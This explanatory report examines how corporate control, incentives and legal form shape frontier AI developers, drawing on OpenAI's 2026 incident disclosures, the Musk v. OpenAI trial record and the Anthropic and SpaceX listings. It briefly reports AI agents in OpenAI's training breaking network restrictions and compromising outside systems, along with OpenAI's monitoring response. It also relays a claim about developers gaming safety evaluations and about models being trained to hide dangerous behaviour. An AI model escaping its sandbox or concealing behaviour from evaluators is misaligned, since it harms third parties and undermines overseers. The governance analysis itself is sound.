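# How internal control and incentives shape the conduct of frontier AI developers

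## What internal control and incentives mean at an AI developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one; Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind are others. Such companies have owners, a board of directors, a chief executive and staff, and corporate law gives each of these groups different powers. Internal control means the powers and procedures inside the company that settle who may start, change or stop something. Incentives are what the holders of those powers stand to gain or lose by using them: money, a lead over a rival, a reputation, a job. (Engineers also speak of "control" when they mean keeping an AI system within its limits, which is a separate matter.)

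By the time outsiders get access to a model, usually on the day of its release, people inside the company have made most of the decisions that determine what the model can do and how well anyone understands it.

### From research idea to release

Managers first decide which research methods to try, how much computing power to set aside and which teams get it. The company then trains the model, usually in two parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, receives a grade for each attempt and adjusts. Staff test successive versions for what they can do and how they behave. Often the company uses the model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, before any customer has it, which is called internal deployment. Finally, the company releases the model and decides who gets access and under what safeguards.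 Everything before release counts as early-stage development.

OpenAI's model Astra went through these stages in 2026, and the company gave an unusually full account of the later ones. The earliest choices were about research. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits the model's good conduct in tests to several long-running projects, including changes to pretraining and more consistent grading in reinforcement learning. That work needed funding well before Astra was ready for release.

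Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests broke through network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI still halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, as its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains.

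On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after evaluations over the preceding days, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. The term comes from OpenAI's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Roughly, a model at that level can discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without a person guiding each step. Because of the finding, OpenAI extended its monitoring requirement from training and evaluations to all internal use of Astra with tools. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it declared that Astra did meet the critical threshold, judged the safeguards sufficient for release, and initially restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

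*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of "potentially hundreds of decisions", and the Astra record shows how much the earlier decisions constrain it. How a model is trained limits what anyone can add at release. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques. An executive deciding on release can put filters around a model or restrict who can use it, but making the model itself refuse more reliably takes more training. What the executive knows about the model also depends on earlier testing. Before August, OpenAI's monitoring focused on the runs it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model had tools, so it did not capture everything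 the models did in training and testing.

Stopping also costs money. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards, and it puts monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) that it monitors. Still, early decisions limit later options without eliminating them. The company did hold back its largest run and change the conditions under which it resumed.

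Internal deployment also affects future models, because staff may use the current model to build the next one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that companies would first use their most advanced systems internally, and judged that governance of this internal use "appears absent". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that in-house choices shape the pace and direction of what later reaches the public, while legal duties apply mainly once a system is released externally. The 2025 judgment is now too strong for OpenAI, whose monitoring rules cover internal use, although OpenAI wrote those rules itself and can change them.

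### Who gets the profits, who votes and who runs the company

Voting control means having enough votes to decide shareholder matters, whatever share of the profits goes with them. An ordinary share carries both a vote and a claim on profits, but a company can separate the two. At Anthropic, for instance, the founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Strategic partners have shares with a financial stake but no vote except where the law requires one, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

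The right to choose directors can also be separated from the size of an ownership stake. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* allows a company's charter to give one class of shares the right to elect some directors. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause. The size of each owner's stake in a developer therefore doesn't establish who can outvote whom, and even the number of votes each owner holds may not show who picks the board.

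Under the same Delaware chapter, the board manages the business or directs its management, unless the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders elect directors, can usually remove them by majority vote, and must consent to some major transactions, but they have no general power to order a training run to stop, however many votes they have. A holder of voting control who wants to stop one must persuade the directors or, where the charter allows it, replace them.

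The chief executive's powers come from the board. Under Delaware law, a company's bylaws or a board resolution set its officers' titles and duties. *The Delaware Way*, the state's account of its corporate law, lists hiring and firing executives among the board's decisions. A board could keep a decision for itself, for example by requiring its vote before the company releases any model above a certain capability. It could also give the decision to a committee of directors, which may exercise nearly all of the board's authority.

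The board cannot easily examine training runs and test results for itself, so it learns about them largely from the executives whose judgement it is supposed to check. The law allows for this dependence by fully protecting directors who rely in good faith on what officers and employees report. Under Delaware corporate law, directors should read such reports critically, but only the information material to the decision before them. The board's power to dismiss executives can also be weaker in practice than on paper. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned a week later.

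Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders fiduciary duties, the legal duties of people who manage others' property. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first and requires them to make good-faith efforts to keep the company within the law. The duty of care requires them to make informed decisions. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. Directors normally breach the duty of care only if they are grossly negligent. A company's charter may also free them from paying damages for carelessness, though never for disloyalty.

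In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) hold that when safety and profit conflict in an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors should choose profit, because the legal norm is to maximize shareholder wealth. They add that the business judgment rule leaves safety-minded managers a good deal of discretion. They attribute much of the pressure towards profit to norms and practices that managers follow whether or not a court would make them.

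### The public benefit corporation

Some developers have chosen a legal form that changes the company's aim. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit corporation as a for-profit company intended to produce one or more public benefits, which its charter must name. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit, but the statute assigns no weights to these. Anthropic took this form. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as letting a board pursue investors' returns and the interests of those affected at the same time. Such a board has a firm legal basis for holding back a lucrative model because it might do harm.

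A board that releases a model has nearly as much legal protection as one that withholds it. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Few decisions by competent people will fail that standard. Owning stock does not by itself make a director conflicted, unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation, so a founder with a large shareholding may generally vote on a release like any other director. If directors without a conflict fail to strike the balance, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purpose of damages unless the charter provides otherwise.

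The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring success. The company does not have to publish the report or obtain outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it.

The form is weakest in enforcement. The people whose interests directors must weigh cannot sue over how directors balance those interests, because the statute provides that directors owe them no duty on account of those interests. Shareholders can sue, but Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth of shares.

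For a very large company, the second figure is much easier to meet. Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share in November 2026 valued it at about $1.1 trillion on shares outstanding, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, 2% of the company is about $22 billion, which only a handful of investors could afford, whereas $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. By listing, Anthropic made such a suit affordable to a small fund. The plaintiffs would still have to meet the usual conditions for suing on a company's behalf, and then show that the board fell below the lenient standard just quoted.

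McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that the public benefit corporation form does little by itself, since a company can use the public benefit as a pretext and the statute's mechanisms will do little to stop it. They see more promise in arrangements that change who chooses the decision-makers, such as a mission body, which is a foundation or trust that can appoint or remove directors to protect the company's stated purpose. The text of the statute supports their view of enforcement. But they may undervalue one effect of the form, which is that directors cannot claim that the law required them to put profit first.

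### Four things that shape a decision

A developer's legal form only partly determines what it does. Any decision, from choosing a training method to approving a release, depends on who has authority, what they know, what they stand to gain or lose, and what outsiders can impose on them.

Authority includes stop authority, the power to halt a training run, an internal use or a release rather than only advise against it. People below senior leadership can hold this power. For example, when OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

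People with the power to intervene won't use it if they don't know there is a problem. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July, according to a United Nations panel's brief recounted by Rosenbacke and colleagues. During those two months, someone with full authority to intervene would have seen little reason to do so.

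Developers have an incentive to continue because one that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier while its rivals carry on and the world is no safer. Inside the company, there is also what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another but knows more and wants something slightly different. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a chain of such relationships, in which society relies on governments, governments on developers, and boards on executives. At each link, the better-informed party may have the stronger reason to proceed.

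Outsiders can change those reasons. Investors can withhold money, courts can award damages and regulators can forbid certain conduct. Outside evaluators have less power. According to the same paper, an outsider can ask, warn or publish at most developers, but cannot stop anything.

By Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition, control exists only if people or bodies that others can identify have the practical capacity to notice when something is seriously wrong, object to the decision, and block, halt or limit the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Those who hold this capacity must also answer for failing to use it. Warnings, audits and published reports do not count as control on their own. The researchers distinguish this institutional control from technical control, which is whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop the system. An off switch protects people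 only if it works and someone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to use it.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule meets much of this definition, since it has a trigger, a deadline and a power to interrupt. However, it gives that power to teams, whereas Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person whom others can later ask for reasons. The rule also applies only to alarms during a run, not to the decision to begin one. Rosenbacke and colleagues also regard a stop that nobody has used or tested as a mere claim. The two-week pause of 2026 is good evidence that OpenAI as a company can stop, but it doesn't show whether one of the paged teams could do so against the chief executive's wishes. The definition comes from a proposal that relies on banking, aviation and medicine for its examples, and Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that theory does not establish that their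 measures would work.

A published principle changes none of these four things. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, and that the company would not bend to business or political pressure, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. He may well mean it, but the promise gives no engineer or director new power to halt a training run, and it does not give anyone test results they would not otherwise see. It does not change pay, the share price or rivals' progress, and it gives outsiders no new way to hold the company to its word. Whether written codes change conduct at all is an empirical question. Institutional theorists use the term "decoupling" for cases where an organisation adopts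 a policy that earns it legitimacy but its staff routinely bypass it.

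## Where evidence of developers' internal conduct comes from

A company's published principles are weak evidence of how its staff behave, unless reading them changes people's decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each calling for an ethical decision. They told one group to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, and gave a control group no such instruction. The instruction had no observable effect on participants' decisions.

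The scenarios were hypothetical, though, and participants spent only a few minutes with the code. Nobody in the study had a manager who would enforce it or a bonus that depended on ignoring it. The result counts against the idea that a written code alone changes conduct, but an enforced rule might work better.

Some companies employ people to put their principles into practice. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied these "ethics owners" in Silicon Valley for *Owning Ethics* and found that they worked within beliefs already common there: that talented technical people are the right ones to judge hard questions, that problems have technical fixes, and that the market limits what a company can do. An ethics owner can propose a new review tool without challenging any of these beliefs, but proposing to give up a profitable product is much harder.

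*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues, 2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. Product launches took priority over their concerns. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethics is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships these workers relied on. Those who raised problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. Ali and colleagues call this decoupling, meaning that companies' ethics policies, practices and outcomes did not match.

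Ethics staff know which arguments they lost, but often not why an executive decided against them. Both studies also cover technology companies in general, not the training of frontier models. Studying that training requires direct evidence, meaning records or observations of what a developer decided and did. Outsiders can rarely watch executives make decisions, although embedded evaluators, who have lasting, employee-like access, are a recent exception. Outsiders mostly rely on records made for another purpose, such as winning a lawsuit or selling shares, and that purpose affects what the records contain.

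### Court records: Musk v. OpenAI

In American civil lawsuits, each side can compel the other to hand over relevant documents through a process called discovery. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before trial, in depositions. Court files may therefore contain messages that their writers never expected outsiders to read. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI made an unusual number of these messages public.

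Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He sued in 2024, when he already had a competing company, xAI. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying a shared understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and of enriching themselves in the process. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted Altman off the board, $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust, and OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he couldn't have sole control.

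Musk lost because he had waited too long. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that he had missed the legal deadline. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. The jurors concluded that any harm to Musk arose before the cut-off dates, which ran from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, as International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) explains. They never weighed whether OpenAI's founders had misused his donations or broken promises to him, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* makes clear. Musk said that he would appeal. (xAI's own appeal against OpenAI, over trade secrets, is a separate case.)

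The verdict therefore settles nothing about the founders' motives. For those, one has to go to the exhibits and the testimony.

The most revealing exhibit was Brockman's private journal. In 2017, while the founders were disputing OpenAI's future structure with Musk, Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics" (Fortune, 2026). *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Brockman had told Musk only days before that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. At the trial, Brockman valued his stake at about $30 billion.

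Brockman wrote another entry in November 2017, after a meeting at which he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. It reads "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and then "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is, loosely, a public benefit corporation.) Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that the judge quoted this entry when she sent the case to trial in January 2026. She also cited a September 2017 email in which Shivon Zilis, who later had children with Musk, told him that Brockman would like to continue with the nonprofit structure.

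The November entry is ambiguous. Its first sentence has no subject in Bloomberg Government's version, and Fortune supplies "[He]". Brockman may have been admitting that he had just misled Musk, or he may have been warning himself against making a promise he might break. People are often candid in private notes, but they also leave out context another reader would need.

How much a document quoted by a judge proves also depends on the stage of the case. When a defendant asks a court to end a case before trial, the judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find for the plaintiff, and reads the evidence in the plaintiff's favour. Gonzalez Rogers called the evidence unclear in January. To get an injunction in 2025, Musk had to show that he would probably win. She found his emails "highly suggestive" but insufficient, and considered the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up", according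 to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that there was still no "smoking-gun document".

Even on a cautious reading, the journal shows that Brockman, one of OpenAI's leaders, was thinking about his own fortune and about escaping a co-founder's control when he considered the company's legal form. OpenAI's public statements about its mission had not mentioned this. It doesn't prove that money decided the matter, because Brockman could have wanted a billion dollars and also believed that OpenAI needed investors to survive.

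There was also evidence about Musk's motives, including that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. In early 2018 he proposed taking control of it, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into Tesla, his car company, but the other founders refused. Before the trial, the judge ruled that his involvement in xAI was relevant to his credibility and financial incentives. Altman testified that the founders had not wanted artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people, to be "under the control of any one person". But both camps were competing for control of the company, and there is little reason in the record to treat either as a neutral guardian of the charity.

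### What sworn testimony can establish

The other major disclosures concerned Altman's leadership and his brief dismissal in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and then its chief scientist, had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the board's independent directors. He testified about it under oath in October 2025, and a forum later posted part of the record as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He confirmed that the memo's first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had sent the memo as a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

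Sutskever testified at the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board (Reuters: *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, also described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. Altman disputed this, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Fortune, 2026).

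OpenAI's lawyer used the deposition to show how little of the memo Sutskever knew firsthand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever had repeated her account of why Altman left an earlier job without asking the executive who had given it to her. He had also repeated her claim that Brockman was "essentially fired" by a former employer without asking Brockman. When the lawyer asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

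One section of the memo concerns who controls a release. It alleged that Altman had misled Murati about a colleague's view of the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release, in connection with the model GPT-4 Turbo. The lawyer asked whether the model had gone through the board, and Sutskever did not know. He also did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed the review. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but only "through secondhand knowledge". Testifying under oath discourages a witness from lying, but it does not make secondhand information firsthand. The independent directors had asked for the memo while they were considering whether to dismiss the chief executive, so its weak sourcing is also evidence of how the board informed itself.

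The transcript is least helpful on incentives. Musk's lawyer asked what Sutskever's OpenAI shares were worth when the board dismissed Altman. Sutskever's lawyer instructed him not to give a figure, but Sutskever did say that he had not been worried about losing the shares. According to a comment at the top of the posted copy, he did not know who was paying his lawyers and assumed it was OpenAI. The copy is also missing pages 133 to 165 and 170 to 299. Lawyers choose which pages to file, and they look for passages that help their client.

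The legal claims also determine what a lawsuit brings to light. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that this case was about donations, promises and personal gain, and that Gonzalez Rogers did not want it to become a debate about AI's dangers. The hundreds of exhibits included emails, diary entries and text messages, but the dispute gave neither side much reason to ask how OpenAI approves a training run. Some of what emerged about training came out by accident. Under cross-examination on 30 April, Musk was asked whether xAI had trained its Grok model on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation. He first said this was common among AI companies, then answered "Partly" when pressed on whether that meant yes.

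The US District Court for the Northern District of California offered the public live audio of the trial from 4 May, according to its notice *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026). Musk had finished his three days on the stand by then, so outsiders have to use transcripts and press accounts for his testimony.

Court records may also become less informative, because executives who followed the trial have good reason to write less down. Sutskever chose a disappearing email because he feared a leak, years before a court heard Brockman's journal. If executives do write less down, records from 2017 could be more candid than any a court obtains about the models of 2026.

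### Securities filings and state agreements

A company that sells shares to the public must file a prospectus and then regular reports, and investors can sue over important falsehoods or omissions in them. That makes these filings the best public source on who owns a developer, who votes, how it pays its leaders and which large contracts it depends on. Outsiders learned from Anthropic's prospectus, for example, that the company's founders hold a majority of the general vote.

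Filings contain much less about how the company builds its models, because the legal test for disclosure is whether a reasonable investor would find a fact important. Losing a contract with a cloud provider easily meets that test, but a safety researcher's objection that delayed a training run by a week probably does not. The section on risks needs careful reading, because companies warn of everything that might go wrong to protect themselves from later lawsuits. A warning about catastrophic misuse in a prospectus is evidence that the lawyers considered the risk, but not that the directors have ever postponed a model because of it.

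Until recently, independent frontier developers were private and filed very little of this kind. In May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, were planning to go public. Each listing adds a document written under similar legal duties, so readers can compare companies on the same points instead of on whatever each chose to publish.

Another source is state attorneys general, who supervise charities. Because OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit, the attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say when the company converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and both negotiated conditions with it. The published terms show what the company was willing to concede to avoid a legal fight, and an official with the power to sue can hold it to them. But the terms don't describe the conduct that prompted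 them, and the public doesn't see most of the documents the officials examined or the demands they dropped. Both sides also have a reason to praise the outcome, since the officials want to show that they protected the public and the company wants to close the matter. If a term requires directors to put safety first on certain questions, outsiders know to look for that in the minutes of later decisions.

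### Incident reports and company surveys

Incident reports give the most direct evidence of the work developers do before release. After its agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, OpenAI described what the agents had done, which runs it had halted and how it had changed its monitoring. Few court exhibits or filings contain that kind of detail. The company has reason to provide it because customers and regulators want an explanation, and an outside victim may publish its own account first.

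A developer that investigates itself decides where the inquiry stops. It can describe a fault in a sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs a model, at length while saying little about who approved the run or whether a deadline affected the choice. It also cannot report what it failed to notice. Passages that embarrass the company therefore deserve more weight than those that flatter it. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools, which is believable partly because the company gained nothing obvious from admitting it. Its claim that the new safeguards are sufficient needs outside support. A report by the victim or an independent investigator can supply some, if the investigator did not depend on the developer for every log.

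A developer that monitors well and regularly discloses what it finds will have more published incidents than one that monitors less closely, so comparing developers by their incident counts would be a mistake.

Researchers can also send every developer the same questions, as they do for company scorecards. This makes gaps visible, since one firm may describe its procedure for halting a training run while another leaves the answer blank. But the answers are still the company's own statements, usually written by policy or communications staff who know that readers will compare them with rivals' answers. A question such as "Do you have a process for pausing training?" encourages a yes. It would be more useful to ask when the company last used the process, who started it and how it affected the schedule. A missing answer is also hard to interpret, because the firm may have declined for legal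 reasons, for lack of time or because it had nothing good to report.

### Interviews, leaks and journalism

Staff can describe what the documents leave out, such as who spoke in a meeting, which objection everyone ignored, and what a manager said afterwards. The company Gladstone AI collected such accounts for a report that the US State Department commissioned. It spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024).

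One of these employees worried about a "lax approach to safety" at their company, which the report traced to a wish not to slow down work on more powerful systems. Another thought that their company had too few measures to contain a highly capable system, although the company expected to build one soon. A person with "direct knowledge" of one developer's practices judged that it was gaming safety evaluations, the tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers who know the questions in advance can adjust a model to pass, and teaching a model to hide a dangerous behaviour is easier than removing the behaviour. The allegation concerns testing before release, which outsiders see very little of.

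Gladstone withheld the names of the individuals and their companies. Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote the report, told Perrigo that this protected people who feared they would lose influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly. It also means that nobody can check a claim against a particular company's records or tell whether several complaints concern the same developer. Harris described the project as a "clearing house" for the concerns of researchers who doubted their employers' course. The interviews are good evidence that certain complaints existed, but such a project attracts worried people, so its "more than 200 experts" can't be used to estimate how many employees are worried. The interviews also date from before March 2024, and the companies and their safeguards have changed a good deal since.

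Surveys with a fixed list of questions can show what share of people give each answer, but they often measure opinions instead of conduct. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that invited 92 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what leading developers should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment. To measure conduct, researchers would ask one developer's staff whether anyone had assessed the risks of its last model, and whether the assessment changed the schedule. An employer can discourage its staff from answering such questions. Former staff may answer more freely, but they know less about current practice, and some may hold a grudge.

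Former employees sometimes make claims about a developer in court filings. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Because the signers are named, readers can ask what each of them was in a position to know, which they can't do with an anonymous interview.

Leaks and investigative journalism are usually faster than any official process. In March 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* published Keach Hagey's account of Altman's dismissal, and about six months later Musk's lawyer put the article before Sutskever as an exhibit. Reporting can combine several sources and include the company's reply, which a single leaked document cannot. However, the source of a leak chooses what to pass on and when, often during a dispute. Readers generally can't see what the reporter held back to protect that source,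 and two anonymous sources may both be repeating one colleague's story. Sutskever's memo had that problem, since many of its pages relied on Murati. Readers need to know how each person learned what they report before treating the accounts as independent.

### Research agendas on corporate governance

Researchers asked for more work of this kind well before the trial. In *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021) described what each group that could influence an AI company could do, including managers, workers, investors, competitors, the media and governments. Their review of earlier literature found little on the overarching issues, although companies already ran most projects that aimed at general AI. They didn't estimate which opportunities mattered most, so their paper is more useful for deciding where to look than for learning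 what works.

Later research agendas for frontier developers turned to the companies' internal workings. They covered which controls developers already have, whether each serious risk has a named senior owner, and whether a committee can stop a model's training or only comment on its release. They also covered questions of cause and effect, such as whether a safety committee works differently in a nonprofit than in an ordinary company, whether it matters how often the committee meets or how the company pays its members, and how much confidential information an outsider needs to challenge the engineers meaningfully. Researchers also wanted to draw on banking, where British rules made senior managers personally answerable for failures and a later review found that these managers had changed how they worked.

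Prospectuses and lawsuits are unlikely to answer most of these questions in full. Minutes, organisation charts and interviews with people on both sides of a disagreement would help, but developers control access to nearly all of them, and those that admit researchers may be the ones that expect to look good. Researchers can still learn something by asking only when a safety committee met, what it had read beforehand and which plans changed afterwards.

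## Control by founders and parent companies

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13.5% of Meta, which runs Facebook and develops the Muse AI models, but he casts 60.8% of its votes. He owns nearly all of Meta's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Meta's other shares, Class A, trade on the stock exchange and carry one vote each.

### How a minority of the shares becomes a majority of the votes

Suppose a founder owns a fraction f of a company's N shares. Each of the founder's shares carries k votes, and every other share carries one. The founder then has kfN votes and everyone else has (1 − f)N. Dividing the founder's votes by the total cancels N and leaves:

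founder's fraction of the votes = kf / (kf + 1 − f)

If a founder's shares carry k votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder has a majority of the votes when their fraction of the shares, f, satisfies kf > 1 − f, or f > 1 / (k + 1). The founder therefore needs more than half of the shares when k is 1, and more than one eleventh, or about 9.1%, when k is 10.

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg held 341.8 million of the 342.4 million class B shares on 1 April 2026. With f at 13.5% and k at ten, the formula gives him 60.9% of the votes. This differs slightly from the official figure because he also controls a few class A shares and other people own a few class B shares. He could sell nearly a third of his stock and still outvote all the other shareholders combined.

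The rocket company SpaceX became a frontier developer in February 2026, when it absorbed Elon Musk's xAI. It went public in June at $135 a share, a price that valued it at $1.77 trillion, and Musk kept 82% of the votes, according to The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026). From the share counts in SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a draft prospectus, his stake comes to roughly 46% of the equity. The formula would give him nearly 90% of the votes, but about 14% of his shares are ordinary one-vote shares, and other insiders hold some of the ten-vote ones. (The same document also gives a figure of 84.4%, which counts 350 million shares that Musk has options to buy.)

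Musk can already vote about 1.3 billion class B shares that will vest only if he and the company meet certain conditions, including performance targets. These shares carry about a fifth of all the votes in the company, although he would have a comfortable majority without them.

### What SpaceX's charter and Texas law remove

Musk could keep control of the board even if his stake fell below 9.1%. SpaceX's charter lets class B holders elect 51% of the directors as long as any class B share exists, so he needs only a majority of that class. The company can issue new class B shares only to him, his family and certain related entities. The shares lose their extra votes when he sells them to an outsider, but not when he passes them to a relative.

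In most companies the board can dismiss the chief executive, but at SpaceX only a majority of the class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), pension funds pointed out that "as a mathematical matter" he can be fired only if he votes against himself. Lucian Bebchuk, who studies corporate governance at Harvard Law School, called the clause "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Controlling shareholders usually leave dismissal to the board and rely on their power to replace the directors, so a board can at least dismiss the chief executive first and risk being replaced afterwards.

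Meta and SpaceX are both controlled companies, meaning one holder has most of the votes for directors. Nasdaq normally requires that independent directors make up a majority of a listed company's board, set executives' pay, and choose board candidates. Controlled companies may opt out of these rules. Meta follows them anyway, and eleven of the twelve people it nominated to its board in 2026 were independent by Nasdaq's definition. SpaceX said in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it would use the exemptions.

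Meta's choice makes less difference than it seems to, because Zuckerberg can elect or remove all of those independent directors. The duties Meta lists for its board committees include overseeing compliance in generative AI and making recommendations on strategy, but not approving or halting a model. In 2026, other shareholders proposed phasing out the extra votes within about seven years, in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, published by the investor network PRI. The proposal won 26.5% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results* in the newsletter corpgov. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, at least two-thirds of the other votes cast were in favour.

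SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024. Its bylaws use recent Texas statutes to make it harder for shareholders to challenge the board:

- A shareholder or group needs 3% of the shares to sue on the company's behalf. At the offering price that is about $53 billion of stock. Delaware sets no minimum for an ordinary suit of this kind.
- A plaintiff must prove that a director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Gross carelessness is not enough.
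- Shareholders give up jury trials, and can bring class actions only if the company agrees. Disputes go to the Texas Business Court or, if a court refuses to transfer them there, to arbitration.
- To put most kinds of proposal to a vote, shareholders must hold $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares for six months, and must solicit the holders of 67% of the votes. Since everyone but Musk holds only about 18%, they would have to solicit Musk himself.

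These rules also affect what outsiders can learn. Greg Brockman's journal became public because Musk's case against OpenAI went to open trial. If a dispute at SpaceX goes to arbitration, anyone who asks a court to confirm or overturn the result must file the papers under seal as far as the law allows.

In its letter *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, urged SpaceX to drop most of these provisions, or at least to end the extra votes within seven years. The funds were worried about their money rather than AI, but a shareholder who thought xAI's models were dangerous would have to use the same votes, proposals and lawsuits.

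### How xAI gave up its public benefit status

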